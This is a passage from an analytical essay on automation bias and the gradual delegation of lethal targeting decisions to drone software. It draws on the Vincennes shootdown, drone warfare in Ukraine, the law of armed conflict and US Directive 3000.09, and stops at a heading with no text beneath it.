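On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew acted against data in their own combat system, Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Two missiles hit the aircraft seven minutes later.

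The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the minutes before the shootdown from the ship's data tapes. About three minutes after take-off, an operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground replied. From then on, most of the control room believed they were tracking an F-14. One officer told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

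In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show that it climbed steadily and was above 12,000 feet when the captain turned the firing key. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The investigators also thought that the petty officer might have misread his screen, or called out the range and been understood to mean the altitude, but they could not determine which explanation was correct.

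The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He relied too heavily on colleagues, much as the Patriot crew relied too heavily on a computer. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens that he and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted one officer for passing on information he had not adequately verified.

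The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight. Their position was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them and they were not under attack. Still, their judgment shows that people could read the data correctly at the time.

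### Had the system identified an airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. The official investigation supports the claim that it was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Aegis had the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and a Mode III IFF code. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III, and the investigators called it the least reliable mode for identification because every aircraft can transmit it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft. The U.S. Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes Mode III as civilian, and this shorthand may be why people came to remember the code as an identification.

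The crew, rather than the computer, labelled the track. An operator first marked it "unknown assumed enemy", and after the mistaken code report the crew entered it as an F-14. The computer had given no identification for them to overrule, but they overlooked measurements that contradicted their own. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

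Crowe was less sure that the errors mattered. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and the captain would probably have acted the same way. He meant this as a defence of the captain, but it also shows how much the initial "assumed enemy" label mattered. The operator had applied that label under a standing directive that covered every track originating in Iran, including scheduled airliners. An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas therefore had to be shown to be harmless, and Crowe told reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that this one was. The commander of Central Command ordered the directive corrected.

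The crew looked for such evidence, but their checks were poor. A sailor searched for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. The ship broadcast warnings, but the investigators found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. When the airliner did not answer, the crew took its silence as a sign that it was hostile, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado's missing reply. When asked to agree to the engagement, the regional commander required only that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had been told it was an F-14 and had no time to verify this.

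Kahn and colleagues present the two cases as opposites, with the Army deferring to the machine and the Navy deferring to people, and conclude that neither approach removes the risk. It is at least as important that both organisations had decided long beforehand what their crews should assume about an aircraft they could not identify, whether through broad computer criteria or a standing order.

### From air defence to drones

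These crews were all still in contact with their weapons. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, and the captain of the Vincennes fired by turning a key. A drone operator who has lost the link can do neither, so the accidents are evidence only about decisions people make before the link fails. The air-defence crews also thought they were about to be hit. An operator attacking a truck usually risks only the drone by holding back, which should make restraint easier.

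The shortage of time does carry over to drone operators. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the captain of the Vincennes had less than that for his final decision, while a drone operator whose video is breaking up may have only seconds. The reliance on a single source of information also carries over, because the operator and the recognition software both depend on the drone's camera. The crew of a second drone, watching from another angle, could provide the independent view that the Patriot battery lacked.

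The closest parallel is between the launcher order and the lost-link default. If a unit has set its drones to return when the connection fails, an operator who flies one towards a jammed village to look around risks little more than the drone. If someone has since changed the setting from return to search, the same flight can end in a strike on whatever the software recognises. An operator who does not know about the change would give the same commands as before and believe the decision to attack was still to come.

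## How reliance on onboard functions can become delegation of the decision to fire

A unit can come to let drones choose their own targets through small changes, such as switching a drone's default response to a lost link from returning to searching, without anyone making that decision all at once. Each change can seem reasonable compared with the one before it.

The pressure behind these changes predates the war in Ukraine. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, a summary of a NATO group's work on uncrewed military vehicles, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) wrote that jamming must not stop an uncrewed aircraft from completing its mission within its rules of engagement. Their example of such a rule allowed force only if the operator authorised it. A drone that loses its link before the attack can meet both requirements only if the operator has given permission beforehand. The earlier he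 gives it, the less he knows about what the drone will meet, so the permission has to be broader. Permission to hit one truck he can see may become permission to hit any truck on a stretch of road.

The table lists five arrangements, ordered by how much the onboard system decides without a person. An army can skip some of them or use several on the same day.

| Arrangement | What a person still decides | What nobody decides any longer | Evidence |
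|---|---|---|---|
| The software steadies the aim | The object, the approach and whether to turn away | Each small correction of the controls | Long established |
| The software finishes an attack on a chosen object (target lock) | The object and the moment to lock | Whether to call off the attack after link loss | Both armies have fielded it |
| The operator authorises a class of targets in an area | The class, area and time, and the object itself while the link works | Which object the drone hits after link loss | Ukrainian participants describe it; scale unknown |
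| The drone searches and strikes, with a pilot in reserve | Whether to stop a strike | Which object to attack, unless the pilot steps in | Tests, and reports about an interceptor |
| The drone has no control link | The class or place to attack, and the launch | Whether to stop after launch | Wreckage and official claims; mass use is a forecast |

### From a steadier aim to a target lock

Software that steadies the aim corrects for wind, vibration and signal delay while the pilot flies. Weapons have long had such aids. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes a natural progression from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release, to laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs. The latest step is recognition systems for which operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area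 in which the weapon may strike them. Over this progression, operators go from aiming with a machine's help to permitting strikes on a whole class of targets.

Relying on such software can be the safest choice. Kahn explains that when an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, its computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. A drone pilot can similarly rely on software to hold the crosshair on a truck, because the job is narrow and the pilot can see at once if the software is doing it badly.

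Jamming makes units want more onboard automation. A pilot who loses the video feed 300 metres from a truck usually loses the drone too, and a function that keeps steering without him could save the attack. Such functions are also cheap. War Room, the online journal of the U.S. Army War College, cites Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, who put the cost of adding AI-based targeting to a drone at as little as 1,000 hryvnias, less than 30 dollars. According to the headline of Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, new Ukrainian AI drones need only 30 minutes of training. That helps a unit short of pilots, but someone with half an hour's training will find it hard to manage without the software.

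Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, told Breaking Defense (2025) that a person has to select the target before the software can fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in about 4 to 36 seconds. If the link is down, nobody decides during that time whether to continue the attack, and 36 seconds is long enough for a bus to drive into the target area. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Russian developers of the Tyuvik drone also say that the operator determines the target and the drone then strikes autonomously.

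The enemy also attacks the operators. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week. Ukrainian front-line units have 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they are supposed to have. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term aim is to let them fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and the ultimate aim is full autonomy. Flying from a distance protects operators and still lets them choose the target, but a longer connection can break in more places, so more attacks depend on what the drone does when it loses the connection.

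### Permission for a class of targets

If the link fails before lock-on, the unit has to choose between losing the drone and letting it search for a target on its own. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* quotes Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, on software that Ukrainians call "Terminator". It switches on when the drone loses communication, analyses the situation and decides whether to attack. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview with a Ukrainian drone company, mentions the Bumblebee drone, which one Ukrainian brigade uses. Its software selects a target, locks on and completes the attack, with or without a pilot.

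Delegation begins with an arrangement in which the operator chooses the target while the link works and the software chooses it if the link fails before lock-on. The same crew can therefore make the decision on one flight and not on the next, depending on enemy jamming. If a unit loses the link before lock-on in one flight out of five, it delegates up to a fifth of its strike decisions. If the enemy brings up more jammers and the figure rises to three in five, the unit delegates up to three fifths, although no commander has given a new order.

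A commander can limit this delegation by restricting attacks to a small area, a short time and a class of vehicle that civilians do not drive. But a unit that keeps losing drones has the same reason to loosen these limits as to lower the software's minimum score.

Militaries also have a reason to make autonomous search the normal mode instead of the fallback. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons, points out that without satellites or a chain of relays, such a weapon can attack only fixed objects with known coordinates. A weapon that searches for its own targets can also attack moving vehicles.

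### A pilot in reserve

When drones routinely search for targets themselves, they find and attack them even with a good link, while a pilot watches and can stop the attack. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan tested this kind of veto in their four-drone simulation, and it led to more strikes on friendly targets. With such a veto, the strike goes ahead unless the pilot objects, so a pilot who is looking at another screen has the same effect on it as one who has studied the picture and agreed.

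Units that want one person to run many drones are drawn to this arrangement. Эксперт's *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, an article in the Russian magazine Expert, argues that the more drones an operator serves, the more often he has to pass the decision to the onboard AI. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this happens. Six drones reach their target area at random moments within the same five minutes, and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's full attention while he chooses a target. That is only two minutes of work. But the chance that no two drones need him at once is

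(1 − 5 × 20/300)⁶,

or about 9 percent. With three drones it is about 65 percent. An operator who looks underemployed on average will therefore almost always have to neglect a drone at some point, and software that acts by itself fills the gap.

The number of targets alone is a weaker argument for delegating the decision to fire. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses video from drones and cameras for commanders, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" its recommendations. Checking 12,000 assets at three minutes each takes 600 hours, a week's work for 15 people. An army short of soldiers could spare 15 analysts, though it may not want to, whereas a pilot whose drones all arrive together can't get another 20 seconds.

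Speed matters more in defence than in attack. Dmytro Sofyna, head of the research company Winstars.AI, told the news agency RBC-Ukraine for its report *Рік до війни без людей?* that after a target is detected, people often pass on and assess information in several stages before anyone acts. An algorithm that takes over some of these stages cuts the reaction time severalfold. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, whose makers intend it to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths. An operator attacking a truck parked behind the front seldom has to decide within a second, and the truck stands among things that must not be hit.

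### No control link

If the pilot never uses the veto, the radio link that makes it possible starts to look like an unnecessary expense. The link also gives the enemy a signal to detect and jam. A unit that leaves the link out still decides where to send the drone and what it should look for, but nobody can stop the attack or see how it ends.

Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone had no antenna, but if it had one, they can't tell whether a pilot was watching. Evidence about whether a pilot was involved is therefore better for drones without a control link than for drones with a pilot in reserve. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, reports that Ukrainian analysts found no external communications equipment in some of the Russian V2U drones they recovered in late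 2025.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones used in these attacks carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Ukrainian specialists believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it selected its own target, probably propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed computers inside two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

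A person seems to have made the most important decision in this strike, although Meduza's headline calls the drone fully autonomous. McAuliffe describes it as a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting, because operators selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point. If so, the three deaths resulted from sending an explosive to a place where civilians buy fuel, not from a recognition error, since the software found what it had been trained to find. The software still chose which object the drone hit, so the operators did delegate a narrow part of the decision.

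### What has happened and what people predict

Sources disagree about whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous drones, partly because they set different standards. McAuliffe writes that Russia reportedly did so in early 2025 with the V2U. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says nobody has fielded "end-to-end" autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the same drone. CSIS means a system that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A drone that falls well short of that standard can still choose which truck to hit, so both accounts may be right. CSIS also found that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, which adds to the confusion.

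Headlines have overstated the best-known Ukrainian claim that drones chose their own targets. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, said that drones had attacked Russian soldiers this way near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which makes it doubtful that they selected targets. According to Lrytas.lt's *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that this was a test and that his side never put the method into wide use. In July 2026 Fedorov said that Ukraine had struck targets in Crimea with a drone that chose them without a radio connection to a pilot, but that it had not mass-produced the drone.

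Russian use may be growing faster. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that in June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, called autonomous target choice the near future for strike drones and said both sides were in the early stages of testing it in combat. By October, UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports, he was saying that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of Molniya drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that navigate by landmarks and can find targets without constant contact with an operator. If he is right, Russia moved from trials to routine use in one sector within about four months. It isn't clear how many of those drones chose a target and how many flew to a point on a map.

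Use on a larger scale is still a forecast. McAuliffe considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within the next few years. President Zelensky has said there is a real chance that AI, and not only people, will be making battlefield decisions next year. Predictions have also underestimated the use of such weapons. Draper and colleagues quote a British air chief marshal, Sir Brian Burridge, who did not believe that armed forces would "be allowed to indulge in robotic warfare", even though the technology would permit it.

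### Why a unit keeps the setting

Suppose a unit's drones search for targets and strike them after losing their communications link, and one strike in ten hits the wrong object. Keeping this setting reflects automation bias if the unit misjudges the software's reliability, but not if it accepts the errors or if someone else has fixed the mode.

A commander who thinks that 2 percent of strikes go wrong and dismisses reports suggesting a higher rate has misjudged the software.

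Another commander may know the true figure and accept it. Svitan defends the "Terminator" mode on these grounds. He says that it comes on only when the drone has used almost all its energy and is well past the point from which it could return. Aborting would not save the drone, so its price no longer matters and the commander only has to weigh correct strikes against wrong ones. If nine strikes in ten are correct, he will favor continuing if he thinks one wrong strike does less harm than nine correct strikes do good. He may be wrong about the harm, especially if the people he might hit are not his own, but he has not misjudged the machine's accuracy.

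Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN give a cruder version of this reasoning, that the sheer number of cheap weapons makes up for algorithms with a 25 percent error rate. That works if the errors are misses, because 1,000 drones will still score about 750 hits. But if the errors are strikes on the wrong object, sending 1,000 drones instead of 100 raises the number of wrong strikes from about 25 to about 250.

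Crews may also have no say in whether a weapon operates autonomously. Headquarters can order this mode, or the manufacturer can build it in, as with a drone made without a radio. Once an operator launches such a drone, how much they trust its software does not affect the strike.

Investigators could tell these explanations apart by asking commanders how often they think the software hits the wrong object and comparing the answers with an independent count. Commanders who have misjudged the software will underestimate its error rate, and many should change the setting once they learn the true rate. Commanders who accept the errors will estimate the rate about right and leave the setting alone, though they should vary it with the stakes, for example by letting drones search empty woodland but not the edge of a village. If an order fixes the mode, crews who distrust the software will use it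 as often as crews who trust it, and usage will change on the date of the order.

An order to rely on onboard software does not rule out automation bias, because whoever wrote the order may have misjudged the software. The American crews who trusted Patriot in 2003 were following their training, so any misjudgment was made by the people who designed that training. Public accounts of drone units lack the records needed to check for such a misjudgment. They contain the arguments of individual experts, who may give journalists a tidier reason than the one the unit acted on.

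### Strikes that nobody sees

Even a careful commander can misjudge the software if he has an incomplete record of its strikes. In a hypothetical example, a unit's drones carry out 100 strikes after link loss, and 10 of them hit the wrong object. Observers see 30 percent of the correct strikes and 10 percent of the wrong ones. That gap is plausible if a second drone watches the target's expected location, because it would not see a hit on a tractor two kilometres away. The unit then sees 27 correct strikes and 1 wrong one, so its apparent error rate is 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent, while the true rate is 10 percent.

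If *e* is the true share of wrong strikes, *w* the share of wrong strikes that observers see, and *r* the share of correct strikes they see, the apparent error rate is

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

The apparent rate equals the true one only when *w* and *r* are equal. Sending twice as many observers to the same places would not correct the difference, although the larger record would look more trustworthy. If they saw 60 percent of the correct strikes and 20 percent of the wrong ones, the unit would count 54 correct and 2 wrong, which again gives an apparent error rate of 3.6 percent.

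If a unit makes 100 strikes, 10 of them wrong, and observers have an independent 10 percent chance of seeing each wrong strike, a unit that assumes every unseen strike was a hit will record an average error rate of about 1 percent. By chance, about 35 percent of such units (0.9¹⁰) will see no errors at all.

These errors affect the reasoned choice described above. On the true figures, continuing after link loss is justified if a wrong strike does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. On the figures the unit sees, the limit is 27 times. If the ratio is between 9 and 27, a commander who reasons soundly from the unit's figures will let the drone continue even though, by his own standards, he should stop it. This is automation bias in the broad sense, because he relies on the software more than its accuracy warrants. A more accurate count would help him more than advice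 to be sceptical of machines.

A unit can also overestimate the software's error rate, because soldiers notice when a drone hits their own trench. If observers saw 30 percent of the wrong strikes and only 10 percent of the correct ones, software with a true error rate of 10 percent would appear to make 3 errors in 12 strikes, or 25 percent, and the unit would trust it too little. The same software could therefore seem unreliable near a unit's own lines and reliable deep in enemy territory, where civilians live and no friendly soldier is watching.

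### Reasons to expect people to keep the choice

Considerable evidence suggests that delegation is neither common nor inevitable. Meduza reports that armies have used machine vision at scale only to finish attacks on targets that an operator has already chosen. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering journal, Valle (2026) found that pilots still fly drones to the target by hand and that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Ukraine's council of arms makers told РБК-Україна that in most systems a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire, and McAuliffe notes that the defence ministry's rules require this. One expert in UNN's article said operators are still needed because only they can yet decide which vehicle is worth following.

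The arms makers behind these statements have a reason to assure foreign partners and the public that people remain in charge, but also a reason to promise buyers more autonomy. "A person decides" can also mean only that someone approves the software's choice. Manufacturers quoted in РБК-Україна's *В ОПК розповіли, як дрони-розвідники літатимуть без керування операторами* expect that within a few years software will find and track targets and the operator will confirm the ones it has picked. Experiments suggest that people are worst at catching a machine's mistakes when the machine proposes the action. According to summaries by Molfar and AIN, SIPRI researchers Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun argued in 2025 that the operator has the last word but chooses among targets the system has already selected. The faster the system supplies them, the less time he has to check each one.

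Distrust does more to limit reliance on onboard functions. The Australian trainees stopped using the labels as soon as they caught one mistake, and a crew that watches its drone swerve into a pile of debris will probably fly the next one by hand. Both sides in Ukraine reacted similarly when machine vision disappointed them, turning to optical fibre, which avoids jamming while keeping the operator in control.

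Units also fear for their own soldiers. The expert who spoke to UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might threaten friendly troops, a risk that falls on the people who choose the setting. Svitan's description suggests that crews take this risk seriously, since they let "Terminator" switch on only far beyond their own positions. This precaution keeps the mode away from friendly soldiers but not from civilians, because the drones then search territory where the unit has no troops of its own.

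Delegation may also improve accuracy. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports developers' argument that self-targeting drones can identify the categories they have learned more precisely than a remote pilot can in battle. This could well be true when the pilot's picture is breaking up and the onboard camera still has a clear view. If, for example, a pilot with a poor picture picked the right vehicle 70 percent of the time and the software 85 percent, then over 100 attacks the pilot would hit 30 wrong vehicles and the software 15. Insisting on the pilot's choice would then cause 15 more wrong strikes, and the added risk to bystanders is a serious reason to consider delegation.

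Comparing the software with a pilot who can hardly see leaves out the option of not attacking, which produces no wrong strikes. Better software is a good reason to stop relying on that pilot, but it doesn't settle whether to attack at all. The developers' claim is also about categories of target, and correctly identifying a tank does not show whether its crew is trying to surrender. This limitation hardly matters in the last seconds of a target lock, but it matters a great deal when a drone has searched alone for ten minutes.

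Losing contact with headquarters need not leave the decision to fire to software. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines two F-35s whose communications fail during a planned strike. The pilots weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to bystanders, decide to continue, and release missiles that refine their own aim on the way in. The decision passes to people closer to the target, but those crews must fly near the enemy, a danger that armies can avoid by using small drones.

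Gradual change has an advantage over a sudden switch, because a unit can test each arrangement before moving to the next and go back if the results are bad. But going back is hard if few people can still do the job. Draper and colleagues warned that operators cut off from the process would lose their skills over time, and a unit whose pilots learned to fly with the software in half an hour may have few who can fly without it. The unit also has to notice that the results are bad. Commanders took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire only after two friendly aircraft had been shot down and the dead identified. A drone unit that sees only one of its ten mistakes may never get such a warning.

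## What law and policy require when the operator cannot intervene

The law of armed conflict imposes duties on people, and once the communications link fails, no one can intervene in the attack. Whether the attack is lawful then depends on what the commander and operator knew and did beforehand.

### Duties before and during an attack

Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail and binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

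Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The standing directive aboard the Vincennes reversed this presumption by requiring the crew to assume every track from Iran was an enemy until someone showed otherwise. A unit also resolves doubt against civilians if it sets the minimum score in its recognition software so low that a drone attacks people rated only slightly more likely than not to be soldiers.

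Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Many states read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time.

Under another clause, an attack already under way "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who has to notice. An operator with working video is the obvious person. After link loss, on a narrow reading, nothing can become apparent to anyone, so the duty never arises and the earlier precautions must be sufficient. On a broader reading, an attacker should not give up the ability to notice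 if it could feasibly have kept it.

The duty to choose suitable weapons and methods somewhat supports the broader reading. If a unit has a fibre-optic drone that would keep its operator in contact until impact, and could use it with little disadvantage, it needs a reason for sending a radio-controlled drone into heavy jamming instead. But neither reading makes it unlawful merely to launch a weapon that nobody can recall. Gunners cannot recall a shell, and military lawyers do not regard artillery as unlawful for that reason.

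### A bus enters the crossroads

In an invented example, an operator finds a military truck standing at a crossroads, sees no civilians nearby, and locks on 15 seconds before impact. Jamming then cuts the link. Buses stop there at random, once every ten minutes on average, and each stays within range of the blast for 20 seconds.

The chance that a bus has arrived by the time the drone hits is about 15 in 600, or 2.5 percent. With a working link, the operator could turn the drone away from any bus that arrived early enough. If signal delay, reaction time and the turn together take five seconds, only a bus that arrives in the last five seconds is in danger, and the chance of that is about 0.8 percent, a third of the risk without the link.

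Suppose a full bus pulls up eight seconds before impact. An operator with a link would see it and would have to turn the drone away, since killing a busload of passengers to destroy one truck would almost certainly be excessive. Without the link, the drone flies on and kills the passengers. The operator has probably not broken the law, because he had looked at the scene, chosen a particular military vehicle and accepted a small risk for a short time. The legal answer changes if the commander knew that a bus was due within the minute and that the enemy usually jammed that road. He should then have waited for the bus to leave, since the delay would have made very little difference to the mission.

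The authorisation becomes weaker as time passes. Suppose that the drone circles for three minutes after losing the link, finds the truck again and attacks. Any bus there now arrived after the operator looked, so the chance that one is there is 20 in 600, or 3.3 percent, the same as if nobody had looked. The chance has hardly risen, because buses are rare at this crossroads, but the commander is now relying entirely on what he knows about traffic in general. At a busy market crossroads, a look just before impact could prevent most of the harm, but a look three minutes earlier would prevent almost none. The truck's crew may also have abandoned it, or a civilian mechanic may be working on the engine.

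If the link fails before the operator has found the truck, the drone may be authorised to strike any military truck within 500 metres of the crossroads. In that case nobody has looked at the object it strikes, and distinction depends on the software and on what share of the vehicles in the area are military. On the busy road in the earlier example, only about half of the objects the software flagged were valid targets. A commander who knew that could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target. He would have a much better case in the vehicle park, where 95 percent of flagged objects were valid. The law sets no percentage, so lawyers could disagree about cases in between.

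Prior authorisation can therefore meet these duties when a person has chosen the object, the scene is unlikely to change before impact, and the drone has only seconds to fly. It can sometimes meet them for a class of objects, but only if the commander has good evidence that almost nothing else in the area will match.

His evidence may also be wrong. Lawyers generally judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time. A commander whose records show a 3.6 percent error rate could lawfully authorise strikes that he would refuse if he knew the true rate was 10 percent. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets gives him a reason to look for strikes missing from his records, but Article 57 does not specify how hard he must look. Lawyers also assess each attack separately. A unit that makes 100 attacks like the one on the truck should expect a bus to be there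 in two or three of them, even if every authorisation was lawful.

### Lost communications in Directive 3000.09

A government can hold its forces to stricter rules than the law does. The best-known policy of this kind is the American Directive 3000.09, which does not bind either army in Ukraine. Its original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), addressed semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It required designers of such weapons for uncrewed platforms to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapons would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected.

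The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, omits that sentence. Its closest provision is a general rule that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The glossary lists communications degradation as one possible cause of a "failure".

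| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Link loss | A specific design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | Stop, or seek input from a human operator | Stop, or obtain input from an operator |
| Supervised autonomous defence exempt from senior review | Of crewed installations and platforms | Also of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles |
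| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, though another paragraph requires legal reviews |

The new text also drops the word "human" before "operator", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Although the sentence on lost communications is gone, the definitions keep most of its restriction on drones choosing targets after the link fails. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Under the 2023 glossary, "a particular model of tank or aircraft, does not constitute a specific target group". A drone that searches for any tank of a given model after losing its link is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if it does this only as a fallback.

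American rules require three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before anyone fields it. The same rule applies when engineers turn an existing drone into an autonomous weapon. Commanders may not make such a change without approval, so a unit could not switch its drones' lost-link default from return to search on its own. A weapon that did not meet the 2012 sentence could still go to senior officials for review. As Horowitz explained in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

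In 2012, a semi-autonomous drone had to be designed so that it would not choose a new target after losing communications. The 2023 definition of semi-autonomous is weaker because it depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If a drone's target lock slips from one truck to another behind smoke, nobody intended the switch, so the drone remains semi-autonomous and its makers only have to reduce the chance of such failures to an acceptable level. The glossary adds that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

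The drone at the crossroads would satisfy the 2023 text. It cannot get more operator input, but it needs none as long as it stays within the intended time and area. When the bus arrived, the drone would have to stop only if the absence of civilians was one of the constraints and its software could detect civilians.

This wording may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed by the end of September 2026, but it isn't clear whether the department has issued the new version. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions should be updated instead of replaced.

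Other American guidance is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcement. The doctrine foresees a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official and the doctrine could both be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But the change it foresees depends on human monitoring,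 and operators cannot monitor a drone that has lost its link.

### Automation bias in international texts

Neither version of Directive 3000.09 mentions automation bias by name, though both require training in a system's limitations. Two international texts do mention it, and Kahn and colleagues quote both in their study of West Point cadets. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 statement that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It calls on states to train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that the personnel can make judgments suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

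The words "or approve" extend the training to the commander who decides in advance whether a drone may continue without its operator. That commander's over-reliance on the system has the greatest effect once the link is lost. But the provision depends on training alone, and the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the machine.

The other text comes from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The group's provisional text of May 2025 called on states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This is broader than the declaration, because measures can include the design of the weapon and checks on its use. The word "detect" could also oblige states to look for the bias, for example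 by comparing what commanders believe about their software's error rate with an independent count. However, "as much as possible" lets each state judge how much is possible.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. Anews reports the consensus but does not list the elements, so it is unclear whether the experts kept the 2025 draft's clause on automation bias.

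### What the November conference decided

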